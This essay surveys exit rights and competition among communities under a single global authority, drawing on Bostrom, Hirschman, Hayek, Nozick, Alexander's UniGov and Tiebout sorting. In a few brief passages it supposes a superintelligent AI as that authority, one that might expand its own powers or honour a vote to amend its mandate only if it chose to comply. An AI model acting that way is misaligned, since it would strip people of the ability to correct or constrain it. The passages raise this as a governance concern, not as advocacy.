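# The right to leave: exit and competition between self-governing communities under a global authority

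## What the right to leave is meant to do

A right to exit is an enforceable claim to leave one's community. Some political thinkers have made it the central guarantee of a world order in which one global authority keeps the peace and the self-governing communities under it live as differently as they like. A community may be a town, a state or, in speculation about minds that run as software, a cluster of computers. The right does not oblige any other community to admit the person who leaves.

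Independent states fight wars and run arms races that none of them can end alone. A global authority could end both, but it could also impose one religion, one economic system or one way of raising children on everyone, and people who objected would have no foreign country to flee to. Advocates of the right to exit therefore want a thin global authority, or top layer, that suppresses violence between communities, guarantees that people can move, and leaves most other questions to the communities.

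### A single authority at the top

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, called a world with one such authority a singleton, which he defined as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". The agency must be able to prevent any threat to its existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and to control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A world republic or a world dictatorship could qualify, and so could even a moral code, if enough people followed it and favoured others who did the same. A government of the whole Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies were within reach.

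A superintelligent AI, meaning a machine far more capable than any human, is one candidate for the global authority. It could gain that position if whoever first took a decisive lead in artificial intelligence used that lead to stop everyone else from catching up. Bostrom imagines that such a machine might be a "subtle enforcer" of a few background conditions, such as security, and that the inhabitants would hardly notice it from day to day. He warns against assuming that it would be as rigid as large human bureaucracies or share their tendency to expand their own powers. He argues only that such a machine is possible, and concedes that some singletons would have exactly those faults. He offers no way of telling beforehand which kind a given machine would be.

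The case for a singleton is that separate powers may be unable to solve some problems, such as arms races or a scramble to colonise space that would use up common resources. The case against it is that a bad singleton, with no rivals and nothing outside it, would not face the pressures that can correct one state among many. When such a state adopts a ruinous economic system, rivals may overtake or invade it, some of its people may emigrate, technology may arrive from abroad, and the sight of more successful societies may encourage reform. Bostrom suggests in passing that a good singleton might reduce the danger by deliberately maintaining a range of different societies within itself. Proposals for a right to exit develop that suggestion in detail. They would restore emigration, imitation and rivalry among the communities, but these would not put pressure on the top layer, which nobody can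 leave.

### Exit, voice and loyalty

The vocabulary comes from the economist Albert Hirschman's book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Suppose a school gets steadily worse. A parent can move her child to another school, which is exit, or she can stay, complain to the head teacher and organise other parents, which is voice. Loyalty is the attachment that keeps her from leaving at once and so gives voice time to work. Exit and voice can help or hinder each other. A head teacher may listen more closely to parents who could plausibly leave. But if the parents who care most about teaching leave early, the school loses its most effective critics, and the remaining families have less chance of improving it.

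Applied to communities, exit means leaving one for another, and voice means trying to change one from within, by voting, protest, complaint or organising. Hirschman (1978), in *Exit, Voice, and the State*, began with peoples who had no state. Among the Nambikuara of central Brazil, families who found a chief too demanding, or bad at finding food in lean times, left to join a band they believed was better managed. He argued that regular departure goes with small groups and the absence of any central authority. It also tends to perpetuate itself, since people who can end a quarrel by walking away have little need to develop politics. But these societies could not match the military power of centralised societies that arose elsewhere and did not allow exit. A global authority that forbids conquest would remove that weakness.

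### Competitive federalism and its relatives

Competitive federalism is the version of the idea that economists know best. Member governments set their own taxes, services and regulations, while a federal government keeps the borders between them open to people, goods and capital. The members then have to compete for residents and investment. Supporters expect this rivalry, known as jurisdictional competition, to make member governments govern better.

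Friedrich Hayek's *The Economic Conditions of Interstate Federalism*, published in September 1939 and reprinted by the Foundation for Economic Education in 2017, is an early statement of the case for open borders within a federation. Hayek thought the main purpose of federation was peace and that open borders were indispensable to it. Tariffs and separate currencies make all the inhabitants of a state gain and lose together, so one dispute after another sets the same populations against each other. With free movement, the people who gain or lose from a given change live in many different states, and alliances shift from issue to issue. Open borders also limit what a member government can do, because a tax that drives labour or capital into a neighbouring state defeats itself. Hayek expected competition between small units to act as a "salutary check" on them while leaving room for experiment.

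Hayek acknowledged that a single state would find it hard to limit even child labour or working hours if its industries competed with those of neighbours that had no such limits. He also expected states to evade bans on tariffs. Existing federations had forbidden tariffs between their members, but the members had used sanitary rules, inspections and fees to much the same effect. The central government would therefore need a general power to forbid obstacles to movement, although it might have no power to act in the states' place. Some economic policies would then be open to neither level of government, and Hayek concluded that a workable federation must have less government overall. He thought peace was worth this loss, though people who want laws such as limits on working hours may disagree.

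Philosophers and essayists have reached similar designs from other starting points. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick proposed a minimal state as the framework for many voluntary communities. None may impose its ideal on the others, and according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick*, each must let disenchanted members leave. Chandran Kukathas, in *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003), defended a society of mutually tolerant associations whose members are free to leave. The essayist Scott Alexander's "Archipelago" is a world of communities with different rules under a central government that guarantees movement between them, and "archipelago" is a good name for all of these designs. Advocates of charter cities, including the economist Paul Romer, propose founding new cities with their own rules and letting people opt in by moving there. William MacAskill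 has described a "morally exploratory world" in which people's free choices would show over time which societies are best. Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* groups this idea with Nozick's and Alexander's.

### Sorting, discipline and variety

Supporters of these designs claim that exit matches people to communities that suit them (sorting), restrains rulers (discipline), and keeps communities different from one another (variety). These claims need separate names because one can be true where another is false.

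Nozick's argument is mainly about sorting. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, he asked readers to imagine one ideal society for Beethoven, Wittgenstein, Henry Ford, Thoreau, Elizabeth Taylor and Moses. He doubted that such a society existed, or that anyone could design it in advance if it did. He preferred what he called a filter, in which people try out communities, abandon the hopeless ones and repair those that show promise. Economists use the term Tiebout sorting, after Charles Tiebout, for people choosing where to live by the local mix of taxes and services.

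The idea that the possibility of exit disciplines rulers goes back at least to the eighteenth century. Hirschman traces it to Montesquieu, who welcomed the bill of exchange, a written order for payment that let merchants send wealth abroad without leaving a trace. Montesquieu thought that rulers who could no longer seize this wealth at will had to govern more wisely than they might have intended. In 1778 the French statesman Turgot applied the idea to people, predicting that America's offer of asylum would oblige European governments to be "just and enlightened". Hirschman, writing two centuries later, was less hopeful, because capital often left countries that planned to tax the privileges of the rich or spread the gains from growth more evenly. The threat of its departure made such reforms harder to carry out, whether or not the ruler was arbitrary.

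Discussions of "diversity" tend to blur the difference between variety among communities and mixture within them. Suppose two towns of a thousand people are each half devout and half secular. Both towns are mixed, and they are almost identical to each other. If all the devout residents move to one town and all the secular residents to the other, variety between the towns rises sharply, but the mixture within each disappears. People who value living among neighbours unlike themselves may regret this change, which an advocate of the archipelago counts as success.

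Both history and the proposals themselves include cases in which one of these claims holds and another does not. Mass emigration from nineteenth-century Europe took discontented people to places they preferred, but it often made life easier for the governments they left. Hirschman noted that the ships carried many actual or potential socialists and revolutionaries, and a study of Italy in the decade before the First World War found that higher emigration went with a lower socialist vote. Emigration thus sorted people but did little to discipline governments. However, several of the same countries were extending the right to vote, and Hirschman suspected that the departure of the disaffected had made this safer.

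Discipline can also reduce variety. In the essay that FEE reprinted, Hayek held that the Soviet Union could never join a federation with free movement and keep its socialist economy. If he was right, the mobility that restrains a bad ruler can also make an unusual economic system unworkable, whatever its residents think of it. Closed borders can preserve differences between communities, but they prevent both sorting and discipline. Variety might not last under MacAskill's version either, since its core idea, as he puts it in the Forethought essay, is that individual free choice would lead the best societies to win out over time. Variety would then be valuable as a way of finding the best societies, and there might be much less of it once they were found.

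### What leaving requires

All of these claims depend on conditions that a legal right does not create by itself. People need somewhere to go, the means to get there and knowledge of the alternatives, and the ruler has to lose something when they leave.

A destination can be empty land or a community willing to take newcomers. Land was enough for the Kayapó, another people of central Brazil. The losers of a formal fight left the village, and Hirschman observes that a breakaway group could apparently manage on its own. Most people today would need an existing community to admit them, and a right to exit does not entitle them to admission. Open land does not guarantee freedom either. Hirschman cites H. J. Nieboer's 1900 argument that plentiful land favours slavery where lords depend on labourers. Workers who could leave and farm for themselves are of little use to a lord unless he can hold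 them by force.

Some people can leave more easily than others. Adam Smith remarked that land cannot be moved, whereas the owner of capital is "a citizen of the world" and can take his capital out of any country that taxes him too heavily. Hirschman argued that in the United States, differences in income and wealth, compounded by racial discrimination, left some people far less able to move than others and contributed to the partial ruin of the big cities. The exit cost is everything a person loses by leaving, including family, language and standing as well as money.

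People decide whether to leave based on what they believe about other places. The Nambikuara joined bands that they believed were better managed, but they could be wrong. Irish emigrants after the Second World War faced less uncertainty because England had a similar environment and a familiar language, and Hirschman links the unusually large outflow to this. A ruler who keeps residents ignorant of life elsewhere can make the right to leave less effective without restricting it.

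Rulers do not always lose when people leave. Many authoritarian governments have been content to see their opponents go, and some have deported them. Even a government that does suffer from emigration can respond in more than one way. Between 1956 and 1961 Ireland lost about 15 people per thousand residents each year. Emigration became an election issue, and in 1958 a national plan to develop the economy and keep people at home met no opposition. Emigration fell considerably in the 1960s, though Hirschman left open how much of the fall was due to the plan and how much to a weakening British economy that could absorb fewer migrants. East Germany, which had lost large numbers of people to West Germany during the 1950s, built the Berlin Wall in 1961. An enforceable right to exit is supposed to rule out the East German response, so that a government that needs its residents has to give them reasons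 to stay.

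## What the global top layer has to do

A right to exit needs an enforcer that can overrule any community that tries to stop its members from leaving. Advocates disagree about what else this enforcer should do. Robert Nozick gave it a short list of tasks and left the details open. Chandran Kukathas would have it do less, Scott Alexander would have it do far more, and Curtis Yarvin would have no such enforcer.

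### Nozick's imagined worlds

Nozick doubted that any one society would suit everyone, so in the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* he used a thought experiment to ask whether a world could at least be the best possible one for each person living in it.

In one thought experiment, you can create the world you would most like to live in by imagining it and its inhabitants. Every rational inhabitant has the same power, and can stay in your world or leave for one they imagine themselves. If too many leave, you can abandon your world and create another. Worlds form and dissolve in this way until, perhaps, some become stable.

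Nozick called a world an association if all its inhabitants may leave, and an "east-berlin" if some of them may not. An association is stable if none of its members can imagine another association that they would rather belong to and that they believe would be stable. The belief condition excludes fantasies such as a world of devoted servants, because the servants would soon leave if they were free to.

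This is also why nobody can exploit the members of a stable association. Suppose you make yourself absolute monarch over a hundred subjects and live off their work. They would be better off in a world without you, so they can all imagine the same one and leave for it. The same argument applies to a ruling family or class. In general, a stable association contains no smaller group whose members would all be better off on their own. Nozick noted that this resembles the core in game theory, the set of outcomes that no coalition can improve on for all its members by withdrawing with what it has.

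Nozick then extended the argument to what each person receives. Whether the others should leave a world that contains you is the same question as whether they should admit you to a world that already contains all of them. They will admit you only if they gain at least as much from your presence as they give up to have you. If a violinist's playing were worth 100 units a year to each of several towns, no town would pay her more than 100, but if one offered 60, another could offer 70. The towns could not collude to keep the price down, because she could always imagine one more bidder, so the offers would rise towards 100. Nozick concluded that each member of a stable association receives her marginal contribution, the difference that her presence makes to the others. The exception is an association whose members unanimously accept some other rule, such as equal shares, which they can do because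 anyone who rejected the rule would move.

In Nozick's model, the creator of a world could imagine people whose greatest wish is to be his slaves. The freedom to leave would not protect them, because he would have designed them to want to stay. Nozick therefore barred creators from imagining people in such a way that, as far as the creator knows, they are bound to want to live in that particular world or to obey a particular person.

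Nozick described his arguments as intuitive and offered no formal proof that stable associations exist. In one of his own examples, a community of n people produces a total benefit of n², shared equally, so each member receives n. Everybody therefore does better in a larger community, and people keep leaving small ones for bigger ones without end.

### From imagined worlds to real communities

As Thousand Nations' *Robert Nozick's Framework for Utopia* (2009) points out, the model assumes that people can leave or create a world without expense or effort. Nozick listed four differences between the model and the actual world. People cannot create the neighbours they want, so a community that would suit someone perfectly may never find enough members. Real communities interfere with one another, while imagined worlds affect each other only by drawing members away. Learning about other communities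 and travelling to them takes money or effort. Some communities may also keep their members ignorant of the alternatives to stop them from leaving.

The philosopher Ralf Bader explains why these differences matter in *The framework for utopia*. He treats stability as proof of a utopia only where nobody is coerced and moving involves no expense or hardship. If nobody leaves under those conditions, everyone must think the place at least as good as any lasting alternative. When moving is expensive or difficult, people may stay somewhere they consider second-rate because the better place isn't worth the move. They may also stay because somebody is stopping them. So when a real community loses few members, we can't tell from the number of departures whether it is well loved or merely hard to leave.

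Nozick also warned that if people cannot meet all the conditions of the model, meeting most of them might be worse than departing from it more radically. He claimed only to have made a case for his framework.

The framework needs a central authority because real communities can attack one another and imprison their members. Nozick's authority would stop communities from invading others or seizing their people and assets, settle conflicts they could not settle peacefully, and enforce each individual's right to leave. He held that this amounted to the minimal state he had defended on other grounds earlier in the book. Under this authority, communities could be thoroughly illiberal. They could restrict books and sexual behaviour, share all income equally, and refuse to let members opt out of the rules without leaving. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political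 Philosophy*, Nozick later held, in 2001, that a society should not coercively demand anything beyond an "ethics of respect", a set of negative rights, which are rights against interference.

Enforcing the right to leave means deciding some hard cases. Nozick asked what should happen when someone wants to leave after his community paid for his education on the explicit agreement that he would use his skills at home, when leaving would mean abandoning his family, or when the community wants to punish him for an offence. He also asked what a person may take with him. He thought children posed harder problems, because they must somehow be told about the range of alternatives, yet their community might think it important that they not learn of a place a hundred miles away with great sexual freedom. Nozick gave no rules for these cases and expected the principles to be complicated. Whoever decides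 the cases needs courts with some authority over contracts, families and crimes in every community.

Communities also change after people have joined them. Nozick conceded that "don't join" is a stronger reply to a stranger than "leave" is to someone who has put down roots, and he recalled that friends of liberty never thought the existence of America excused the practices of tsarist Russia. He suggested that people joining a community sign a contract requiring it to compensate dissenting members if it later departed from an agreed structure. They could use the money to leave. This would help people who can bargain when they join, but people born in the community have had no such chance.

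### Kukathas and Yarvin

Kukathas asks less of the centre. In *The Liberal Archipelago* he pictures society as a sea of islands, each an association with its own authority. The state is one more association, whose job is to keep the peace among the others. He bases the freedom to leave on freedom of conscience, arguing that nobody should have to live under an authority their conscience rejects. But he does not ask the state to make associations just, to educate their children for life elsewhere or to reduce what people lose by leaving. He holds that a person can be free to leave even if she would lose nearly everything by doing so.

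Kukathas takes this position because he fears concentrated power. A state strong enough to correct injustice inside every association could also impose its own idea of justice on all of them, and he would rather tolerate some oppressive associations than create such a state. The people inside those associations, above all women and children, would suffer as a result, and critics have attacked him for accepting this. His design also depends heavily on conditions outside the association, since a woman who leaves with nothing needs another association to take her in.

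Yarvin, a software developer who wrote under the name Mencius Moldbug, proposes a world with no central authority. His Patchwork consists of thousands of small sovereign territories, each run for profit by a joint-stock company. Residents have no vote, and they are supposed to be safe because a company that treats them badly will lose them as customers. If a company decided it could earn more by stopping its residents from leaving than by pleasing them, the residents would depend on other companies finding it worthwhile to intervene.

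Alexander treated his proposal as related to these. In a variant opening of his essay, which survives in an anonymous comparison of two drafts, he wrote that Nozick, Moldbug and he had all reached the same utopia, from libertarian, conservative and liberal principles respectively. But the three differ over who would guarantee free movement, which Alexander's version covers in by far the most detail.

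### The duties of UniGov

Scott Alexander's *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014, reproduced on Slate Star Codex Abridged) begins with a wizard who reveals an unsettled archipelago. He gives a ship to any group of friends large enough to found a self-sustaining colony. Most colonies adopt a charter, which may set up an absolute monarchy or a direct democracy, and admit only people who agree with it. The wizard then organises a united government, UniGov, and gives it a growing list of duties.

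UniGov begins by banning war. Every community contributes to a common military that crushes any invader. UniGov therefore needs more force than any likely alliance of communities, and a way to collect from a community that stops paying. Nozick's authority has the same duty and would need much the same power.

UniGov also controls spillovers, the harms that one community's activities cause in another. If some communities emit so much carbon that the warming threatens others, UniGov orders them to stop and can send the military if they refuse. This is a natural task for a peacekeeper, but it requires measurements, a judgement about how much harm is too much, and the power to reorganise a community's industry. Earlier in the essay, Alexander gives a good reason to be uneasy about such power. He argues that once governments may act against indirect harms, every faction describes what it dislikes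 as a harm and the old struggles for control resume. He offers no rule to stop communities from doing the same when they complain to UniGov. A devout community could claim, for instance, that a casino town across the water was corrupting its young.

The third duty, which he calls preventing "memetic contamination", deals with some of these complaints. Each community decides how much outside information it wants. Nobody may broadcast objectifying media into a community that has rejected it, or bring televisions to people who have chosen to live without modern technology. UniGov therefore has to police signals and trade. But the power to refuse information belongs to the community, and an individual member may want what her neighbours have voted to keep out.

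UniGov must also protect the right to leave. Anyone can go to a nearby UniGov embassy and ask for a free ticket out. If a community blocks the way, threatens the person's family or applies the slightest coercion, UniGov "burns their city and salts their field". The phrase is comic exaggeration, but enforcing the right would require a permanent UniGov presence in every community, investigators who can establish what was said in private, and punishments. Actually destroying a city would also punish residents who had coerced nobody, some of whom might have been planning to leave.

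Alexander recognises that a ticket is little use to a child who does not know she can leave, or who has been taught that leaving is wicked. UniGov therefore imposes strict laws on child-rearing. Whatever else children learn, they must all take a class in which a UniGov representative describes the other communities, gives "a basic non-brainwashed view of the world" and explains where to ask for a way out. This is the most intrusive power on the list. Somebody must write the syllabus and decide which beliefs count as brainwashing, and in a community founded on revelation that decision may contradict the founding belief. The class also conflicts with the promise that communities can choose their own contact with the outside.

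UniGov directly rules a capital that takes anyone who wants to come, so everyone who leaves a community has at least one certain destination. To keep this promise, UniGov has to run a city with housing, schools and police, and find room for everyone who arrives. It must also set the city's laws. Any law on marriage or schooling will seem biased to some communities, though Alexander imagines the capital as an inoffensive, neutral option.

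The next duty is to deal with people who take advantage of a community's generosity. Alexander's example is a community that taxes its residents heavily to pay for excellent schools. Parents might move there while their children are young and leave when the schooling ends. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the schools cost 10,000 a year per child and the extra tax is 3,000 a year per adult. A couple with one child who stay for twelve years pay 72,000 extra and receive 120,000 worth of schooling. Communities can refuse to admit obvious opportunists, and Alexander suggests that UniGov should also make such people pay a higher tax in their new homes. He first considers sending the money to the old community, but worries that a lesbian separatist would have to subsidise the Christians who oppressed her, so he proposes that UniGov might keep it. UniGov would need records of where people had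 lived and what they had received, as well as some test of motive, and it would be taxing the movement between communities that it exists to protect.

The last duty is to help founders. People who gather enough support receive a ship and can settle uninhabited land. This requires UniGov to control the unclaimed land, decide how much support is enough and resolve rival claims to the same island.

Alexander says that UniGov does very little. He calls it the perfect night-watchman state, one that only guards against force, except that it also has duties towards children and evens out taxes. Those are large exceptions, and UniGov also regulates pollution and information, governs a city and distributes land. In a passage on racial segregation, Alexander adds taxes that would move money from richer communities to poorer ones. UniGov is small only in that it leaves most questions about how to live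 to the communities.

*Urgent Coordination Problems Require Narrow Mandates*, a Substack essay, says UniGov has one very narrow task, to make all societies respect the right of exit. Alexander's text does not support that reading, but it is useful to consider what UniGov would need if this were its only task. It would still need the embassies, the investigators and the force to back them up, so even a narrow mandate can require officials in every town. It would also need some form of the lessons if the right is to mean anything for children.

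### A teenager who wants to leave

In Alexander's example, a daughter of conservative Christians turns out to be an atheist and a lesbian. She walks into the embassy and flies to a more congenial island the next day. Suppose she is fifteen and her community has forbidden books and broadcasts from outside. Several things have to happen for her to reach that island.

A child must first know that other islands exist and that she may go to them. Her parents have good reason to keep this from her, and in Alexander's scheme she knows only because a UniGov teacher has told her. Suppose the elders accept the teacher but tell the children afterwards that everything in the class was a temptation. UniGov can allow this, in which case the lesson may achieve little, or it can regulate what parents say about the lesson at home.

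The embassy must then decide whether the choice is hers to make. Alexander writes that she can go the second she decides to, and gives no minimum age. A fifteen-year-old who has thought about leaving for two years has a much stronger claim than a seven-year-old who has just quarrelled with his mother, and many cases will lie between them. An official or a judge has to draw the line, which means UniGov decides when parents' authority ends. The communities are likely to disagree deeply about that.

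Her family and neighbours may also make claims on her. The community has paid for her schooling, and she may have younger brothers and sisters to look after. Nozick raised both problems without solving them. A court might dismiss the debt because a fifteen-year-old has hardly agreed to repay anything, but it would need the authority to hear the case. Her parents may also tell her that they will never speak to her again if she leaves. UniGov forbids coercion, and this may well feel like coercion to her. But her parents are free to choose their company, and an authority that punished them for breaking off contact would be dictating family life. Alexander does not say whether such a threat counts as coercion.

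A minor who leaves her community needs a guardian, a school and a place to live when she arrives. The community she has chosen may refuse to admit her, but the capital has to take her, so UniGov becomes responsible for raising her.

Kukathas's weaker centre would provide no compulsory class and no free flight. The girl would have to hear of the alternatives by chance and find her own way to people willing to shelter her. Her community would keep far more of its independence, but she would be much less likely to get away. No version of the top layer can give both the girl and her community all that they want, and Alexander gives the top layer extra duties largely because he takes her side.

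### The authority that nobody can leave

Alexander's answer to oppression is that people can leave. But moving to another island does not free them from UniGov, which rules the capital, supplies the ships and sends its teachers to every island. A desperate person might still flee the archipelago for the "barbaric" world outside it. Under a global authority that refuge would be gone too, and the threat of departure would restrain the communities but not the authority.

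A user who first posted as EverythingWrongWithSSC pressed this point on the forum LessWrong some time after November 2017, in *Why I think Archipelago is the worst post on Slate Star Codex*. The critic asked who would serve in the military, who would control it, who would appoint the teachers and who would write the curriculum. Alexander describes no checks and balances. Communities pay taxes to a government in which they have no stated say, which the critic called taxation without representation. The central government would then make the important decisions, whatever the communities did.

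Other parts of the critique are weaker. The critic objected that a story involving a magician could teach nothing about actual politics, and commenters replied that a simplified model can help people judge whether a change, such as the secession of Texas or California, moves towards the archipelago or away from it. The critic also predicted that people would flee at the first punishment until communities had shrunk to one or two members, but argued that the need for goods would keep people in large, oppressive ones. Both forces may exist, but the critique gives no reason to expect either extreme. The complaint that residents would have no say in decisions is unfair to the communities, which Alexander allows to be direct democracies, but it does apply to UniGov, because he never explains how anyone would choose or remove its officials. Nozick at least acknowledged the problem of controlling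 a central authority strong enough to do its job, though he set it aside, saying that he had nothing to add to the existing literature on federations and the separation of powers.

The same difficulty appears in writing about a world transformed by advanced AI. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, a survey posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2026, describes one cluster of visions as a liberal pluralism built on exit rights, and lists enforcement as a major gap in it. Visions that rely on abundance can claim that actors will cooperate because they benefit from it, but exit rights need courts, treaties or some other institution able to constrain very powerful actors. That institution is itself a "non-exitable enforcement layer". According to the survey, this is probably not fatal, since classical liberals have long accepted a state in the same role, but it is a greater concern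 where some actors are vastly more capable than others. The argument concerns institutions that nobody has built, and the survey offers no evidence of how they would behave.

The most direct liberal reply is to give the top layer a narrow mandate, so that there is less to fear from it even if nobody can leave it. A short list of powers makes abuses easier to recognise, but someone has to interpret the list, and a guarantee of exit can be read broadly. Almost anything a community does to make itself attractive, cohesive or devout could count as pressure to stay. The top layer could therefore interfere extensively in schools and families while claiming only the power to enforce the right to leave.

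Independent courts could interpret the rules. A community that thought a UniGov lesson amounted to propaganda could sue, and so could a resident whom an embassy had turned away. This would work only if the people who command the military obeyed judgments against them. Countries have sometimes secured that obedience through their constitutions, usually with help from elections, a free press and officials who would refuse an unlawful order. Alexander relies on the patriotism of the islanders, who are proud of UniGov and mostly happy to pay its taxes. That pride might lead them to defend its constitution, but it might also make them slow to notice when UniGov breaks it.

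Another reply is to divide control. The communities could keep their own troops and lend them to the centre for particular operations, or an assembly of communities could hold the budget while a separate body commanded the force. No single office could then seize everything. But a force that needs many communities to agree may fail to act when a popular or powerful one stops its members from leaving. The communities might also agree too readily, and combine against a small one that they all dislike. One hope in the survey is that technology will make defence easier than attack, so that power could remain dispersed. That would protect communities from one another and from the centre, but it would also protect a community that was holding its own members captive.

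These replies all rely on voice, through courts, assemblies and elections, rather than on exit. Nobody can leave the top layer, so only voice can hold it accountable. People who care little about politics in their own community, because they can always move, would still need to take part in politics at the top.

Another question is whether they could ever change the framework itself. Nozick thought it should be permanently voluntary, although individuals could bind themselves by contract, and he accepted that this closed off some choices in advance. The survey suggests a rule that is entrenched but not permanent, like a constitution that people can amend only with broad agreement, but concedes that a rule that is hard enough to change is in practice locked in. Whether an amendment took effect would then depend largely on who enforced the framework. Human soldiers and officials can refuse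 to carry out an order, and their refusal has sometimes led to amendments in the past. If the enforcer were a single AI system far more capable than anyone it governed, a vote to change its mandate would take effect only if the system complied.

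## How moving sorts people into communities

Suppose the top layer does its job and people can move freely. The best-known argument that they will end up in communities that suit them comes from Charles Tiebout, who was thinking of American suburbs. He claimed that by choosing where to live, people also solve a problem that Paul Samuelson and Richard Musgrave, two leading economists of the 1950s, thought no market could solve.

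### Why people hide what they want

Samuelson defined public goods as goods that everyone enjoys in common, so that one person's use leaves no less for anybody else. A flood wall is one example. Suppose it costs 10,000 and would protect 100 households, each willing to pay up to 150 for it. The households should build the wall, since it is worth 15,000 to them. But if the town asks each household what the wall is worth and taxes it accordingly, a household that says it is worth nothing pays no tax and is still protected if the others fund it. Every household therefore has a reason to understate the wall's value, and the town may never build it.

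Shops avoid this difficulty because a customer who won't pay for shoes goes without them. Governments rely on politics instead. According to Tiebout (1956), in *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures*, they form some idea of what a typical voter wants and then tax people by their ability to pay. He considered this unsatisfactory and looked for an arrangement that, like a market, would make people reveal their preferences, satisfy those preferences and charge people accordingly.

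Tiebout had suggested one as a student in Musgrave's seminar in 1951 or 1952. Fischel (2006), in *The Tiebout Model at Fifty*, reports a conversation in which Musgrave recalled that Tiebout made the suggestion jokingly and that it was hard to tell how seriously he meant it. A few years after the seminar, a colleague at Northwestern University complained about the cost of local services in Evanston, Illinois. Tiebout asked him why he didn't just move, and soon afterwards wrote the article.

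### Tiebout's answer and its assumptions

Samuelson and Musgrave had assumed that a central government provides public goods. In the United States, local governments provided many of them, including police, schools and parks. In fiscal year 1954, local governments spent about $17 billion on goods and services, while the federal government spent about $15 billion excluding defence. A family leaving the city could choose among many suburbs with different taxes and services, and Tiebout compared this choice to a shopping trip. A family that settles in a town with high taxes and good schools shows that it prefers those schools to lower taxes elsewhere. It gains nothing by pretending not to care about schools, because it has to live in the town to use them.

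In his model, local governments make no attempt to find out what residents want. Each has a fixed package of taxes and services, and the popular packages attract people. The more communities there are and the more they differ, the closer each person can come to an ideal package. The model depends on seven assumptions:

1. People are fully mobile, and move to the community that best satisfies their preferences, which do not change. Otherwise someone's address would reflect the trouble of moving as well as what they want.
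2. They know how taxes and spending differ between communities. A move based on a mistake would reveal only the mistake.
3. They have a large number of communities to choose from. With only three, most people would have to accept a package that suited them poorly.
4. Jobs do not restrict their choice. Tiebout imagined that everyone lived on dividends, so that nobody would pick a town for its wages.
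5. One community's services neither help nor harm another. People therefore have to live in a town to benefit from what it provides.
6. For every package of services there is an optimal number of residents, at which the cost per resident is lowest. Some fixed resource, such as land, stops the community from simply growing, and this determines how many communities there will be.
7. Communities below the optimal size try to attract residents, larger ones try to lose them, and those of the right size try to stay as they are. Their efforts steer people towards an arrangement in which every community can keep its costs low.

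Tiebout illustrated the fixed resource with a beach. A town of 13,000 has 600 yards of beach and needs 500 to satisfy its residents. It cannot double in size, because 26,000 people would need 1,000 yards. If more than 13,000 people want to live there, the rest must find a similar town or accept one they like less. Without such a limit, and with an endless supply of communities, the theory would allow each person to become a separate municipal government, and Tiebout saw that this would make the theory trivial.

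He also knew that real towns affect one another. A town benefits if its neighbour sprays trees against Dutch elm disease, and suffers if its neighbour neglects law enforcement. Where such effects were large, he accepted some integration, citing the state police and the FBI as examples. This is similar to UniGov's duty to control spillovers, but smaller in scale.

Moving costs were harder to set aside. If lifeguards across the country win higher wages, taxes rise in every town with a beach. A resident who rarely swims must then decide whether lower taxes elsewhere are worth the cost of moving. Tiebout treated that cost as the price of registering a demand, and accepted that the higher it was, the worse the match between people and services would be.

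### Two towns

To see what sorting can achieve, suppose two towns, Ashby and Barton, each have 100 residents, of whom 51 want policy A and 49 want policy B. Each town decides by majority, so both adopt A, and 98 of the 200 people live under a policy they reject.

Free movement doesn't help them immediately, because a dissatisfied resident of Ashby who moves to Barton finds the same policy there. But if three of them move together, Barton has 52 supporters of B against 51 of A, and its policy changes to B. The 46 supporters of B still in Ashby now have a reason to follow, and Barton's supporters of A have a reason to leave for Ashby. When they have all moved, Ashby has 102 people who want A, Barton has 98 who want B, and everyone lives under the policy they prefer.

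Moving costs change this result. Suppose that living under the right policy is worth 10,000 to each person and that a move costs 4,000. The sorting takes 100 moves, which cost 400,000 in total, and the benefits are worth 980,000. These go to 98 people, including the supporters of B who already lived in Barton and did not have to move. But Barton's 51 supporters of A spend 204,000 to get back the policy they started with. If a move costs 12,000, nobody moves. If it costs 9,900, each move is still worth making once Barton has changed its policy, but together the moves cost 10,000 more than the benefits they bring. Penn (2004), in *Institutions and Sorting in a Model of Metropolitan Fragmentation*, makes the general point that moves can benefit each person who makes them and still reduce total welfare, because one community's choices affect the choices open to its neighbours.

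Some people may also be unable to afford to move. If this keeps 20 supporters of A in Barton, they become a minority among its 118 residents. Far fewer people than before live under a policy they reject, but these 20 used to belong to the majority, and now they can't leave or expect to win a vote.

Next, suppose that moving is free but that the only employer is a factory in Ashby, too far from Barton for anyone to commute. If all 200 people need a wage, they all have to live in Ashby. A then wins by 102 votes to 98, and 98 people again live under a policy they reject. Anyone who inferred their preferences from their moves would wrongly conclude that they favoured A. *Tiebout Sorting and Neighborhood Stratification* (2011) used detailed census data to estimate how far the location of jobs keeps neighbourhoods mixed. In its model, cheaper commuting led people to sort themselves markedly more.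 People who can earn a living from anywhere come closest to the dividend-holders Tiebout imagined.

A service that needs many users causes a different problem. If a hospital requires 150 residents, neither of the sorted towns, with 102 and 98 residents, can support one. If everyone cares more about the hospital than about the policy, all 200 may gather in one town, where the 98 supporters of B are again in the minority. Alternatively, 50 supporters of B could keep a small town without a hospital, while the other 48 bring the larger town to 150 and put up with policy A. The towns could also share a hospital, but they would have to divide its cost, and each would have a reason to understate what the hospital was worth to it, as each household did with the flood wall.

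### Voting rules and sorting

Before the three friends moved, a better arrangement was possible for Ashby and Barton, but no one could start it alone. How easily communities escape from such a position may depend on how they make decisions.

Kollman, Miller and Page (1997), in *Political Institutions and Sorting in a Tiebout Model*, studied how people sort into communities using a computer simulation in which citizens both vote and move. *Public Choice Tiebout Sorting*, Schwabl's later version of the model, gives every citizen a positive or negative value for each of several yes-or-no issues. Citizens compare all the communities' policies and move to the community that suits them best, if they can afford to. The parties in each community then poll a tenth of the local voters, try random changes to a few of their positions, and keep a change if it would win them more votes. The community votes,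 its policy shifts, and the citizens compare communities again.

Kollman and his co-authors found that some political institutions become unstable when citizens disagree a great deal. These institutions served citizens relatively poorly when there was only one jurisdiction, but relatively well when people could choose among several.

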